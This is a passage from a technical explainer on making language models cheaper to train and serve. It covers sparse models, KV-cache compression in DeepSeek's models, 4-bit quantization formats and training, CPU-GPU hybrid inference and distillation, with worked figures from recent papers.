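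Sparsity has two other drawbacks that operation counts don't capture. Sparse models usually train at lower utilisation, because the work is split into smaller pieces. They also need more training text. At 20% activation, Li and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model used 4.6 times as much as the dense one. Repeating a smaller set of text barely changed how well the models predicted new text, but it hurt their knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter sparse model scored 32.9% on MMLU with fresh text and 24.6% with repeated text, no better than guessing.

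### Why long texts fill the memory

In each attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The model compares a new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the results determine how much of each earlier value it mixes in. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the system can keep them in the KV cache, which grows with every token:

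cache per token = layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

Attention runs several comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In Llama 3.1 405B, groups of heads share keys and values, so each of the 126 layers stores only eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, which makes 2,048 numbers per layer. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 516 kilobytes per token.

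V3 uses multi-head latent attention. One matrix compresses the token's list of numbers into a much shorter one, the latent vector, which the system caches instead of the full keys and values. Other matrices can rebuild every head's keys and values from the latent vector. Training adjusts all these matrices together, so the model learns a compression that keeps the information attention needs. The system also caches a second short list, shared by all heads, that records the token's position. The two lists total 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that is 70 kilobytes per token, about a seventh of Llama's figure.

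### Compressing neighbouring tokens together

Latent attention shrinks each token's entry but still stores one entry per token in every layer. The *DeepSeek-V4* models merge the entries of neighbouring tokens, using two methods in alternating layers.

Compressed sparse attention produces one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted mix of eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. For each new token, a small component called the lightning indexer scores all the entries using short keys and 4-bit arithmetic, and the main attention step reads only the highest-scoring ones. In V4-Pro it reads 1,024 entries, which stand for about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of a million-token text.

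Heavily compressed attention combines every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them instead of selecting some. These layers give a coarse view of the whole text, while the others pick out details. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

DeepSeek gives the size of V4-Pro's cache only as a ratio, about 2% of a common design that stores eight keys and eight values per layer at 16 bits. With 61 layers, that design needs 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, so V4-Pro would need about 5 gigabytes. Counting the entries gives about the same total. Each entry holds 512 numbers, 64 at 16 bits and the rest at 8, which takes 576 bytes. About 30 layers with 250,000 entries each take 4.3 gigabytes. The indexer's keys add about half a gigabyte if the system stores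 them at 4 bits, and the heavily compressed layers add little.

The table shows the cache for one document of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and one of a million.

| Model | Cache per token | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | 516 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | about 0.5 GB | about 5 GB |

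The million-token figures for the first three models are hypothetical. V3, for example, accepts at most 128,000 tokens. If an H100 held only caches for the shorter document, it would have room for one user of Llama, 11 of V3 or about 160 of V4-Pro. The cache also slows generation, because a model with ordinary attention reads all of it for every new token. An H100 takes about 15 milliseconds to read 52 gigabytes from its memory and 2 milliseconds to read 7 gigabytes.

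Part of the 14-fold reduction in cache size from V3 comes from 8-bit storage. V4-Pro's cache would be nearly twice as large if it were stored entirely at 16 bits, so merging tokens accounts for a roughly eightfold reduction.

DeepSeek itself compares V4-Pro with V3.2, an intermediate model that already used sparse attention. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per generated token and 10% of its cache. The 27% is an estimate in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which adjusts the count of operations for their precision. On short texts, where attention accounts for little of the arithmetic, V4-Pro needs more operations than V3.2 because it activates 49 billion parameters rather than 37 billion.

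The loss of quality from compression is harder to estimate. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with long texts. But V4-Pro also differs from earlier DeepSeek models in size, training data and optimiser, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of compression. If the indexer overlooks a relevant passage, the model can use only the coarse entries.

A small cache also takes little space to store. When many requests start with the same document, DeepSeek loads the compressed entries from disk and skips most of the work of processing the document again. The uncompressed entries for recent tokens would take about eight times as much disk space as the compressed ones, so DeepSeek can leave them out and recompute them from the last 128 × 61 (about 7,800) tokens.

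### The cost of serving a sparse model

Cache size matters especially for sparse models. In a dense model with B users, each parameter the chip reads serves B tokens. In V3, an expert gets on average B × 8/256 tokens, which is one for every 32 users. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, call this half of a double penalty. The other half is that the experts take up memory that could hold caches, so fewer users fit on the chips and each expert gets even fewer tokens.

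The two AMD researchers reduce the problem to two numbers. The first, s, is the share of experts that a token uses. The second, q, is how many times larger than the sparse model's active part a dense model must be to match its quality. For the feed-forward layers:

(bytes read per token, sparse) / (bytes read per token, dense) ≈ 1 / (q × s)

V3 has s = 1/32, so if q is 4, it reads eight times as many bytes as a dense model of the same quality. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate that, with texts of 128,000 tokens, a dense model of equal quality would generate 4.5 times as much text as V3 on the same hardware.

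This is a model of performance, and nobody has built the dense counterpart to check it. The value of q is also sensitive, because the researchers derive it by raising the ratio of two models' prediction errors to roughly the 13th power. A 1% change in that ratio shifts q by 14%.

The formula also breaks down for very few users. A single user's token reads eight experts per layer, while the dense model with q = 4 would read the equivalent of 32. If tokens are routed independently, the sparse model reads less until there are about four users. A service with tens of thousands of simultaneous requests can give every expert plenty of tokens. The penalty is therefore worst for an operator with a moderate number of users, long texts and little memory. V4's smaller cache helps that operator because more users fit in memory. Switching to the dense model would also help, but someone would first have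 to train it, using about four times the compute per token.

### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while a chip serving few users reads the model's parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The large model keeps only the drafted tokens before the first mistake, so the text is as good as it would be without drafting.

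V3's drafting add-on is a single extra layer that DeepSeek trained to predict one token further ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues report that the full model accepts 80% to 90% of the drafted tokens. If a is the acceptance rate, each pass yields 1 + a tokens on average, or 1.8 to 1.9, which fits the 1.8-fold speedup they measured. Longer drafts would yield 1 + a + a² + … tokens if a stayed constant, but guesses further ahead are usually less accurate. V4 also drafts only one token.

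A sparse model running for a single user probably gains less. Two tokens usually use different experts, so checking a draft means reading almost 16 experts per layer instead of eight. With V3's parameter counts, each pass then reads about 1.5 times as many parameters, and the speedup falls from 1.85 to about 1.2. The speedup would be higher if neighbouring tokens often shared experts. A large service avoids the problem because its many users' tokens already use nearly all the experts in every pass.

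### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

When serving a single user, V3 needs a lot of memory but reads only a small part of it for each token. A server can therefore keep the experts in its ordinary memory, which is slower than a GPU's but much cheaper. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of ordinary memory at about $3 per gigabyte, against $30 for the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre GPUs. At 8 bits per parameter, the memory for V3 would cost about $2,000 instead of $20,000.

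Usually, a consumer GPU handles attention and the shared expert, which every token needs. The CPU computes the selected experts where they are stored, so the system never has to copy them to the GPU. Zhao and colleagues report that the program KTransformers runs the "complete" V3 this way at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000.

"Complete" probably doesn't mean at full precision. According to Wang and colleagues, KTransformers generates about 16 tokens per second with a 4-bit version of V3, and 22 if it also changes which experts the tokens use. Their system runs V3 and its reasoning version, R1, at the original 8 bits and reaches 21.5 tokens per second, or 28 at 4 bits. It uses a bigger machine, with two server CPUs, 1.15 terabytes of memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. Cloud services commonly aim for at least 20 tokens per second for each user.

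Long prompts are harder because the model processes all the tokens together, so it uses nearly every expert and requires far more arithmetic than a CPU can do quickly. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would take about 100 seconds to process a 32,000-token prompt. Their system streams the experts to the GPU, loading the next ones while the GPU works on the current ones, and finishes within 30 seconds. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes a more flexible system that measures how long computing and copying take and assigns each expert to the CPU or the GPU during the run.

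Additional users slow such a server down because their requests use different experts. With two users at once, Wang and colleagues' machine generates 33.6 tokens per second in total, or about 17 for each. That is enough for one person or a small office. At that rate, the machine would produce about 2.9 million tokens a day.

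## Storing and computing with fewer bits

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. For example, a server that runs DeepSeek-V3 from ordinary memory generates text faster when it stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8. Developers can quantize a finished model, train a model to tolerate quantization, or do the training arithmetic itself in fewer bits. Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory on almost any chip, but low-precision arithmetic speeds up training only on chips built for the format.

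### Rounding a block of weights

A 4-bit number has 16 codes. In the most common 4-bit format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most of a model's parameters, also called weights, are far smaller than 6, so the software divides a group of weights by a shared scale factor before rounding them. It stores the rounded values and the scale factor, and later multiplies them to recover approximate weights.

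If four weights are 0.12, −0.07, 0.30 and −0.21, the scale must be 0.30 / 6 = 0.05 for the largest to become 6.

| Weight | Divided by 0.05 | Rounded | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.07 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −4.2 | −4 | −0.20 | +0.01 |

Adding a fifth weight of 3.0 to the group raises the scale to 0.5. The first two weights then round to zero and the other two come back as 0.25 and −0.25, so this one outlier erases most of the information in the other four.

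Block scaling limits the loss of accuracy by giving each small block of weights its own scale. Smaller blocks are more accurate but need more scales. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the industry standard MXFP4, NVIDIA's NVFP4 and Huawei's HiFloat4 (HiF4).

| Format | Values per block | Scales | Bits per value, with block scales |
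|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 bits per block, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 bits per block, plus one 32-bit scale per matrix | 4.5 |
| HiF4 | 64 | 32 bits per block, in three levels | 4.5 |

MXFP4 can't use a scale of 0.05, because that isn't a power of two. If it rounds the scale up to 0.0625, the weight of 0.30 is decoded as 0.25. NVFP4's scales aren't limited to powers of two, so they can get much closer to 0.05. HiF4 has one main scale for 64 values and adjusts it with single bits for groups of eight and of four. Its 4-bit values are evenly spaced, from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25.

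### Compressing a finished model

Anyone who has a model's weights can round them without retraining it. Two early methods did this more carefully than the example above. GPTQ (2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far. AWQ (2024) runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, and rescales them so that they lose less precision. Both became standard ways to store weights in 4 bits while the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. A later method, SINQ (2025), needs no sample text.

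Another method from 2025, Four Over Six, addresses the wide gap between 4 and 6 in the list of available values. It tries two scales for each block, one that makes the largest weight 6 and one that makes it 4, and chooses between them. In the example, the second scale is 0.075 and the weights come back as 0.1125, −0.075, 0.30 and −0.225, which reduces the sum of the squared errors by about 40%. The drawback is that every block must be quantized twice.

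Compression does more harm to models that have trained for longer. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that the loss of quality grows with the amount of training text, until additional text makes the compressed model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) tested Pythia, a family of models with published copies from many points in training. The researchers used GPTQ to compress copies trained on up to 300 billion tokens, at 2, 3 and 4 bits, and found that copies trained on less text lost less quality. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many, so simple rounding could be a bigger problem for current models than it was for Pythia.

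Operators can also compress the KV cache. In a model with latent attention like DeepSeek-V3, each token's cache takes up 576 bytes per layer at 8 bits per number. *AscMLA* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 356 bytes by storing most of the cache at 4 bits. Across V3's 61 layers, this would reduce the cache from 35 to 22 kilobytes per token. The paper's program ran attention 1.24 times as fast as the faster of two 8-bit programs. In a full service running Kimi-K2.6, the program raised throughput by 18.8% at the highest load tested.

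However, the attention step's output differed from the 8-bit version's by 13% on average on artificial data. Outliers are again part of the reason, because a few large entries can set one of the scales for a whole token. An error in one step doesn't translate directly into wrong answers, but errors could matter more in long texts. Zhou and colleagues measured attention error only on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, although they measured speed on texts of up to 256,000.

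### Training a model to tolerate 4 bits

DeepSeek used quantization-aware training for V4's experts, which hold most of the model's parameters. Late in training, the system rounds the 32-bit master copy of each weight to MXFP4, expands the result to 8 bits and computes with that. It then applies the gradients to the master copy as if no rounding had happened. Over many steps, the weights shift to values that still work well after rounding.

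Expanding the weights from 4 to 8 bits loses no information as long as the scales of neighbouring blocks don't differ too much. DeepSeek checked that they don't, so it could reuse its 8-bit training software unchanged. When the model generates attempts for reinforcement learning, it uses the 4-bit weights directly, which reduces memory traffic.

V4's published test scores don't isolate the effect of the 4-bit experts. V4-Pro scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, level with GPT-5.4 and 3.5 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate change, DeepSeek cut the attention indexer's scores from 32 to 16 bits. This doubled the speed of selecting entries, and the indexer still found 99.7% of the right ones.

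The memory savings are easier to calculate. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The table shows how many Huawei Ascend 950DT chips the model's weights alone would fill, both with the 144 GB of memory per chip that Huawei first promised and with the 96 GB in its later specifications.

| Storage | Weights (TB) | Chips with 144 GB | Chips with 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3.2 | 23 | 34 |
| 8 bits | 1.6 | 12 | 17 |
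| 4.25 bits (MXFP4) | 0.85 | 6 | 9 |

The last row is a minimum, because the parts of V4 outside the experts mostly keep higher precision. Six chips with 144 GB each would have only 14 GB left in total for that extra precision, all users' caches and everything else, so a working server would need more chips. Even so, going from 16 to 4 bits cuts the number of chips by nearly three quarters, one of the largest reductions available for inference to a developer under a purchase limit.

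### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Before training V3 mostly in 8 bits, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. According to the V3 technical report, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek considered this within the normal variation between runs.

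Four bits are much harder. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and compares it to the same model trained in 8 bits with DeepSeek's method. That run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of V3's main training run. NVIDIA needed four measures to keep it stable:

- **High-precision layers.** About 15% of the network, mostly at the end, stays at 16 bits. With every layer at 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.
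- **Random Hadamard transforms.** The system mixes the numbers in a block so that an outlier spreads over all of them. In a simple case, (0, 0, 4, 0) becomes (2, 2, −2, −2). Because it transforms both matrices in a multiplication, the effects cancel out in the product.
- **Stochastic rounding.** A gradient of 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60% and 3 with a probability of 40%. The average is still 2.4, so rounding errors don't build up in one direction over many steps.
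- **Two-dimensional scaling.** Training uses each weight matrix once by rows and once by columns. Square blocks of 16 × 16 weights make sure that both uses see the same rounded values.

The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. Test results were mixed.

| Test | 8-bit training (%) | 4-bit training (%) |
|---|---|---|
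| MMLU | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.1 | 55.9 |

The 4-bit model did worse on competition maths and coding, which could mean that low precision hurts difficult tasks most. NVIDIA suspects noise in the coding tests, because the MBPP+ score fell at the last measurement. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned in NVFP4 did about as well as 16-bit ones on problems from AIME, a demanding maths competition, but neither result is conclusive.

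Recipes have improved since. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for a dense 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81% above for a sparse 30-billion-parameter model. With NVIDIA's original recipe, these gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. But the new recipe still has to keep the last 15% of the network at 16 bits. Without that, training of the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

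The high-precision layers remove much of the speed gain. NVIDIA's GB200 chips multiply 4-bit matrices four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and GB300 chips six times as fast. If 15% of the work stays at 16 bits, the matrix arithmetic overall runs 2.8 times as fast on a GB200 and 3.4 times as fast on a GB300. Training entirely in 8 bits would already double the speed of that arithmetic.

Closing the loss gap also takes more training. In another comparison by NVIDIA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5% higher than with 16-bit training, and one trained with NVFP4 ended about 1.5% higher. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more text to match the NVFP4 model. If every percentage point requires that much extra text, closing a 1.2% gap would take about 45% more. That would cancel the advantage over 8-bit training on a GB200 and leave around 20% on a GB300. This is a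 rough extrapolation from a single comparison, and NVIDIA found that switching to 16 bits near the end of training reduces the gap. Training for longer also adds operations that count towards a legal threshold.

### Huawei's HiFloat4 experiments

Chinese developers have limited access to NVIDIA's newest chips, so it matters whether 4-bit training would also work on Huawei's. Taghian and colleagues at Huawei trained OpenPangu-1B, Llama3-8B and the sparse Qwen3-MoE-30B on 50 billion tokens each. They compared the 4-bit formats HiF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 with ordinary 16-bit training. All linear layers except the input and output layers used 4-bit values, and these layers accounted for 77% to 96% of the computation.

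On the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the stabilisers, which included Hadamard transforms and stochastic rounding. MXFP4 could also use truncation-free scaling, which adjusts the scale so that no value exceeds the format's maximum. For NVFP4, the researchers counted the 32-bit scale for each matrix as a stabiliser, although NVIDIA treats it as part of the format.

| Format | Stabilisers | Loss above 16-bit training |
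|---|---|---|
| HiF4 | None | 1.55% |
| HiF4 | Hadamard | 1.19% |
| MXFP4 | Hadamard, stochastic rounding, truncation-free scaling | 1.79% |
| NVFP4 | Any combination without the matrix scale | Diverged |
| NVFP4 | Matrix scale | 2.00% |
| NVFP4 | Matrix scale, Hadamard | 1.42% |
| NVFP4 | Matrix scale, Hadamard, stochastic rounding | 1.27% |

Huawei's summary of the study highlights the figures of 1.55%, 1.79% and 2.00%. That comparison understates NVFP4's performance because it leaves out two of the format's three stabilisers. With all three, NVFP4 beats HiF4 without stabilisers and comes close to HiF4's best result. HiF4's clearer advantage is that it relies less on stabilisers. NVFP4 covers a much narrower range of magnitudes, so without the matrix scale, some blocks contain values too large or too small for it to represent. Stochastic rounding, which improves NVFP4's results, made HiF4's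 much worse.

The next table shows the results for each format with its best stabilisers. The results for the smallest model are averages of four runs, which is probably why they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1 | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 4.6 | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |

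Taghian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the differences between HiF4 and NVFP4 from random variation. They ran each of the larger models only once. Neither format had consistently better test scores. Averaged over seven tests, HiF4 lost the least accuracy on the two dense models, but on the sparse model NVFP4 lost 0.91 points and HiF4 lost 1.18.

The study also can't show that HiF4 saves time or energy. No Ascend chip could compute in HiF4 or MXFP4, so the researchers rounded the numbers to each 4-bit format and then did the arithmetic in 16 bits. This gives a realistic picture of accuracy, but the runs were no faster than ordinary training.

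Another weakness is that Huawei's runs were short. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of NVFP4 recipes doesn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often look better at first. Their run with every layer at 4 bits looked stable for 300 billion tokens before it diverged. Huawei also put nearly every layer at 4 bits, but stopped at 50 billion tokens. Its largest run took about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1,500 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3. HiF4 is therefore promising, but nobody has tested it at a useful scale.

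### What scaling laws predict

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how low precision will affect larger models. Kumar and colleagues propose that training in fewer bits acts like reducing the number of parameters. *QuEST* (2025), which presents a method for training with very few bits, uses a version of the same idea:

L = A × (N × eff(P))^−α + B × D^−β + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the precision. A, B, E, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their experiments. eff(P) is the share of a parameter's usefulness that remains at precision P. If it were 0.7 at 4 bits, for example, a 10-billion-parameter model would perform like a 7-billion-parameter one.

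Ignoring the scales, four 4-bit parameters take up as much memory as one 16-bit parameter, so under the formula, a 4-bit model is better than a 16-bit model that uses the same memory if eff(4) is above one quarter. With QuEST's method, models with 4-bit weights and activations (the intermediate results) performed slightly better for their size than 3-bit models and consistently better than models at higher precision. Training stayed stable even at 1 bit. But a model with four times as many parameters takes four times as many operations to train on the same text, so using more parameters at lower precision suits developers who are short of memory more than those who are short of compute.

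*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) describes a harder limit, a critical amount of data beyond which more training text makes a low-precision model worse. It also finds that the best precision rises with the available compute, so 4-bit training may work in small experiments but not at the frontier. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model is some evidence against that, because it trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter and its loss followed the 8-bit model's throughout. Any critical amount of data for that recipe must be larger, but nobody has published a 4-bit training run of DeepSeek-V3's size to test the recipe at that scale.

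### Chips that lack the format

A chip without native support for a number format has to convert the numbers before multiplying them. DeepSeek-V4, for example, multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations, which on existing chips has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers. For now, the 4-bit weights help by reducing storage and memory traffic. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do this multiplication a third more efficiently.

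Even that gain is smaller on Huawei's Ascend 910. In *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture*, He, Niu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that stores weights in 4 bits and computes in 16. Reading a quarter of the data should make it up to four times as fast when memory is the bottleneck, but the best speedup they measured over ordinary 16-bit multiplication was 1.48 times. The chip converts numbers in one type of core and multiplies matrices in another, and the two can exchange data only through main memory, so the converted weights have to be written there and read back. They conclude that 4-bit storage lets an Ascend 910 hold larger models but doesn't yet make them much faster.

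Low-precision training therefore depends on the hardware that export controls restrict. The official US measure of a chip's performance doesn't capture this because it multiplies speed by bit length, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves it unchanged. A developer with older chips can still store and send numbers in 4 bits and compute in 8. Taghian and colleagues cite a 2026 project that trains sparse models this way on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H800. This method reduces memory use and network traffic, but the arithmetic still runs at 8-bit speed.

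### Models on a gaming card

Quantization has its most visible effect on consumer hardware. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory. A model with 33 billion parameters needs 66 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but less than 19 GB at 4.5 bits, which leaves room for the cache.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models that could run on such a card, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. The open models in its comparison had up to 33 billion parameters. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. By the time EXAONE came out, the best score was 87%, from xAI's Grok 4.

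Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Compression could lengthen the lag further, because public leaderboards don't necessarily cover the 4-bit copies that fit on a gaming card. The data end in August 2025, and newer small and frontier models have been released since then. Quantization explains only part of the result, since many of these small models were also trained on the outputs of much larger ones.

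## Distillation, pruning and reuse of existing models

A developer who can download or query a strong model doesn't have to repeat all the training that produced it. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Pruning cuts parts out of an existing model, and fine-tuning continues its training on new data. All three can take a tiny fraction of the compute that someone else used to train the original model.

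### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before writing the next one. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. In distillation, a student model also learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives the alternatives. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, so the student learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than a random word.

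If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and training averages it over all positions in the text. It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 100% for the token that came next, so the loss is −log q for that token.

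This method needs the teacher's full probabilities and is simplest when both models share a vocabulary. Developers can get those probabilities from their own models or from open-weight ones, but companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text.

### Training on written answers

A student can also be trained with the ordinary loss on text the teacher generated. Each token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it carries less information than the full set of probabilities, but enough text makes up for that. Developers can also discard wrong answers, which makes the training data better than the teacher's average output.

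DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 (2025) contains the best-known test of distillation against direct reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with worked solutions, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. For comparison, it trained a separate copy of one of these base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

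| Model | AIME 2024, maths (%) | GPQA Diamond, science (%) | LiveCodeBench, coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled model scored highest on all three tests and came within 10 points of a teacher about 20 times its size. It also took little compute to train. If the average example had 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure) and the student was trained on each one twice, fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. That is 0.04% of the compute Alibaba had used to train the base model on 18 trillion tokens, and one server with eight H100s could do it in under a week. But this comparison excludes the reinforcement learning used to train R1, which was needed to produce the worked solutions the student learned from.

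### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on its teacher's text doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, because the training examples don't cover what follows a bad step in a long solution. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the attempts. The teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives only one signal per attempt, such as whether the final answer was right.

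The loss usually swaps the two models, giving the reverse KL divergence, D(q‖p). The swap matters when a student is too small to copy everything. For example, a teacher might assign 49% probability to each of two good ways to continue a solution and 2% to nonsense. One student spreads its probability evenly, while another puts all of its probability on one method.

| Model | Method A | Method B | Nonsense | D(p‖q) | D(q‖p) |
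|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
| Student 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student 2 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The first loss favours Student 1, which produces nonsense a third of the time, because this loss heavily penalises a student for missing anything the teacher would produce. The reverse loss favours Student 2, which uses only one method, but reliably.

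Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had already been trained on written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800, about a tenth as many. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher model.

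The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes a newer use, which is to merge several models into one. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as maths, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Each specialist learned from examples in its field and then went through reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that field. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for short and long reasoning. A single student then learned from more than ten of these teachers, with the loss:

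L = Σ w_i × D(q‖p_i)

Here p_i stands for the probabilities of teacher i, and w_i is the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher. DeepSeek wants the student to follow the maths specialist on maths problems and the coding specialist on coding problems.

Earlier systems saved work by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student had written. DeepSeek found this estimate noisy and often unstable, so it compares them for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary the size of V3's (128,000 tokens), one teacher produces about 1.3 billion probabilities for a single 10,000-token attempt.

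DeepSeek used to train one model on a mixture of tasks with reinforcement learning, but it entirely replaced that stage with distilling specialist models into one. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the loss of quality that often comes from training on such mixtures or from averaging the specialists' weights. This saves little training, though, because DeepSeek had to train all the specialists itself.

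### When distilling beats ordinary training

A fair comparison has to count the teacher's work. The student trains on each token, at about 6 operations per parameter, while the teacher only runs, at 2:

compute per token ≈ 6 × student parameters + 2 × teacher parameters

Training a 2-billion-parameter student alone takes 12 billion operations per token. Running a 20-billion-parameter teacher adds 40 billion, which makes the total more than four times as high. Ordinary training could therefore use over four times as much text with the same compute. Storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them for several students spreads the teacher's computation across them.

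*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) predicts a student's loss from its size, its training tokens and the quality of its teacher. For a student of a given size and compute budget, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training only if the teacher is large and well-trained enough. With any given teacher, ordinary training eventually does better if the student gets enough compute or text. A likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities contain errors, and a student with enough data of its own gains nothing by copying them.

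If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation is better than training the student directly, up to a certain amount of student compute that rises with the student's size. A developer who has to train a teacher just to produce one student would generally do better to train the student directly. Distillation therefore saves the most compute for a developer who gets the teacher from someone else.

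Distillation can also help developers who are short of text rather than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains several models on the same small dataset and averages their predictions, which works better than any one of the models but takes a lot of compute to run. A single model distilled from this ensemble, at an eighth of its size, kept 83% of the improvement. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, so it isn't clear that the same share would hold at the scale of current models.

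### Where students match their teachers

Small student models copy reasoning much better than knowledge. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's score. But it did worse than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (33.8% versus 49.9%) and scored only about half as high on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o wasn't its teacher, but the comparison shows that a small student's abilities can be very uneven.

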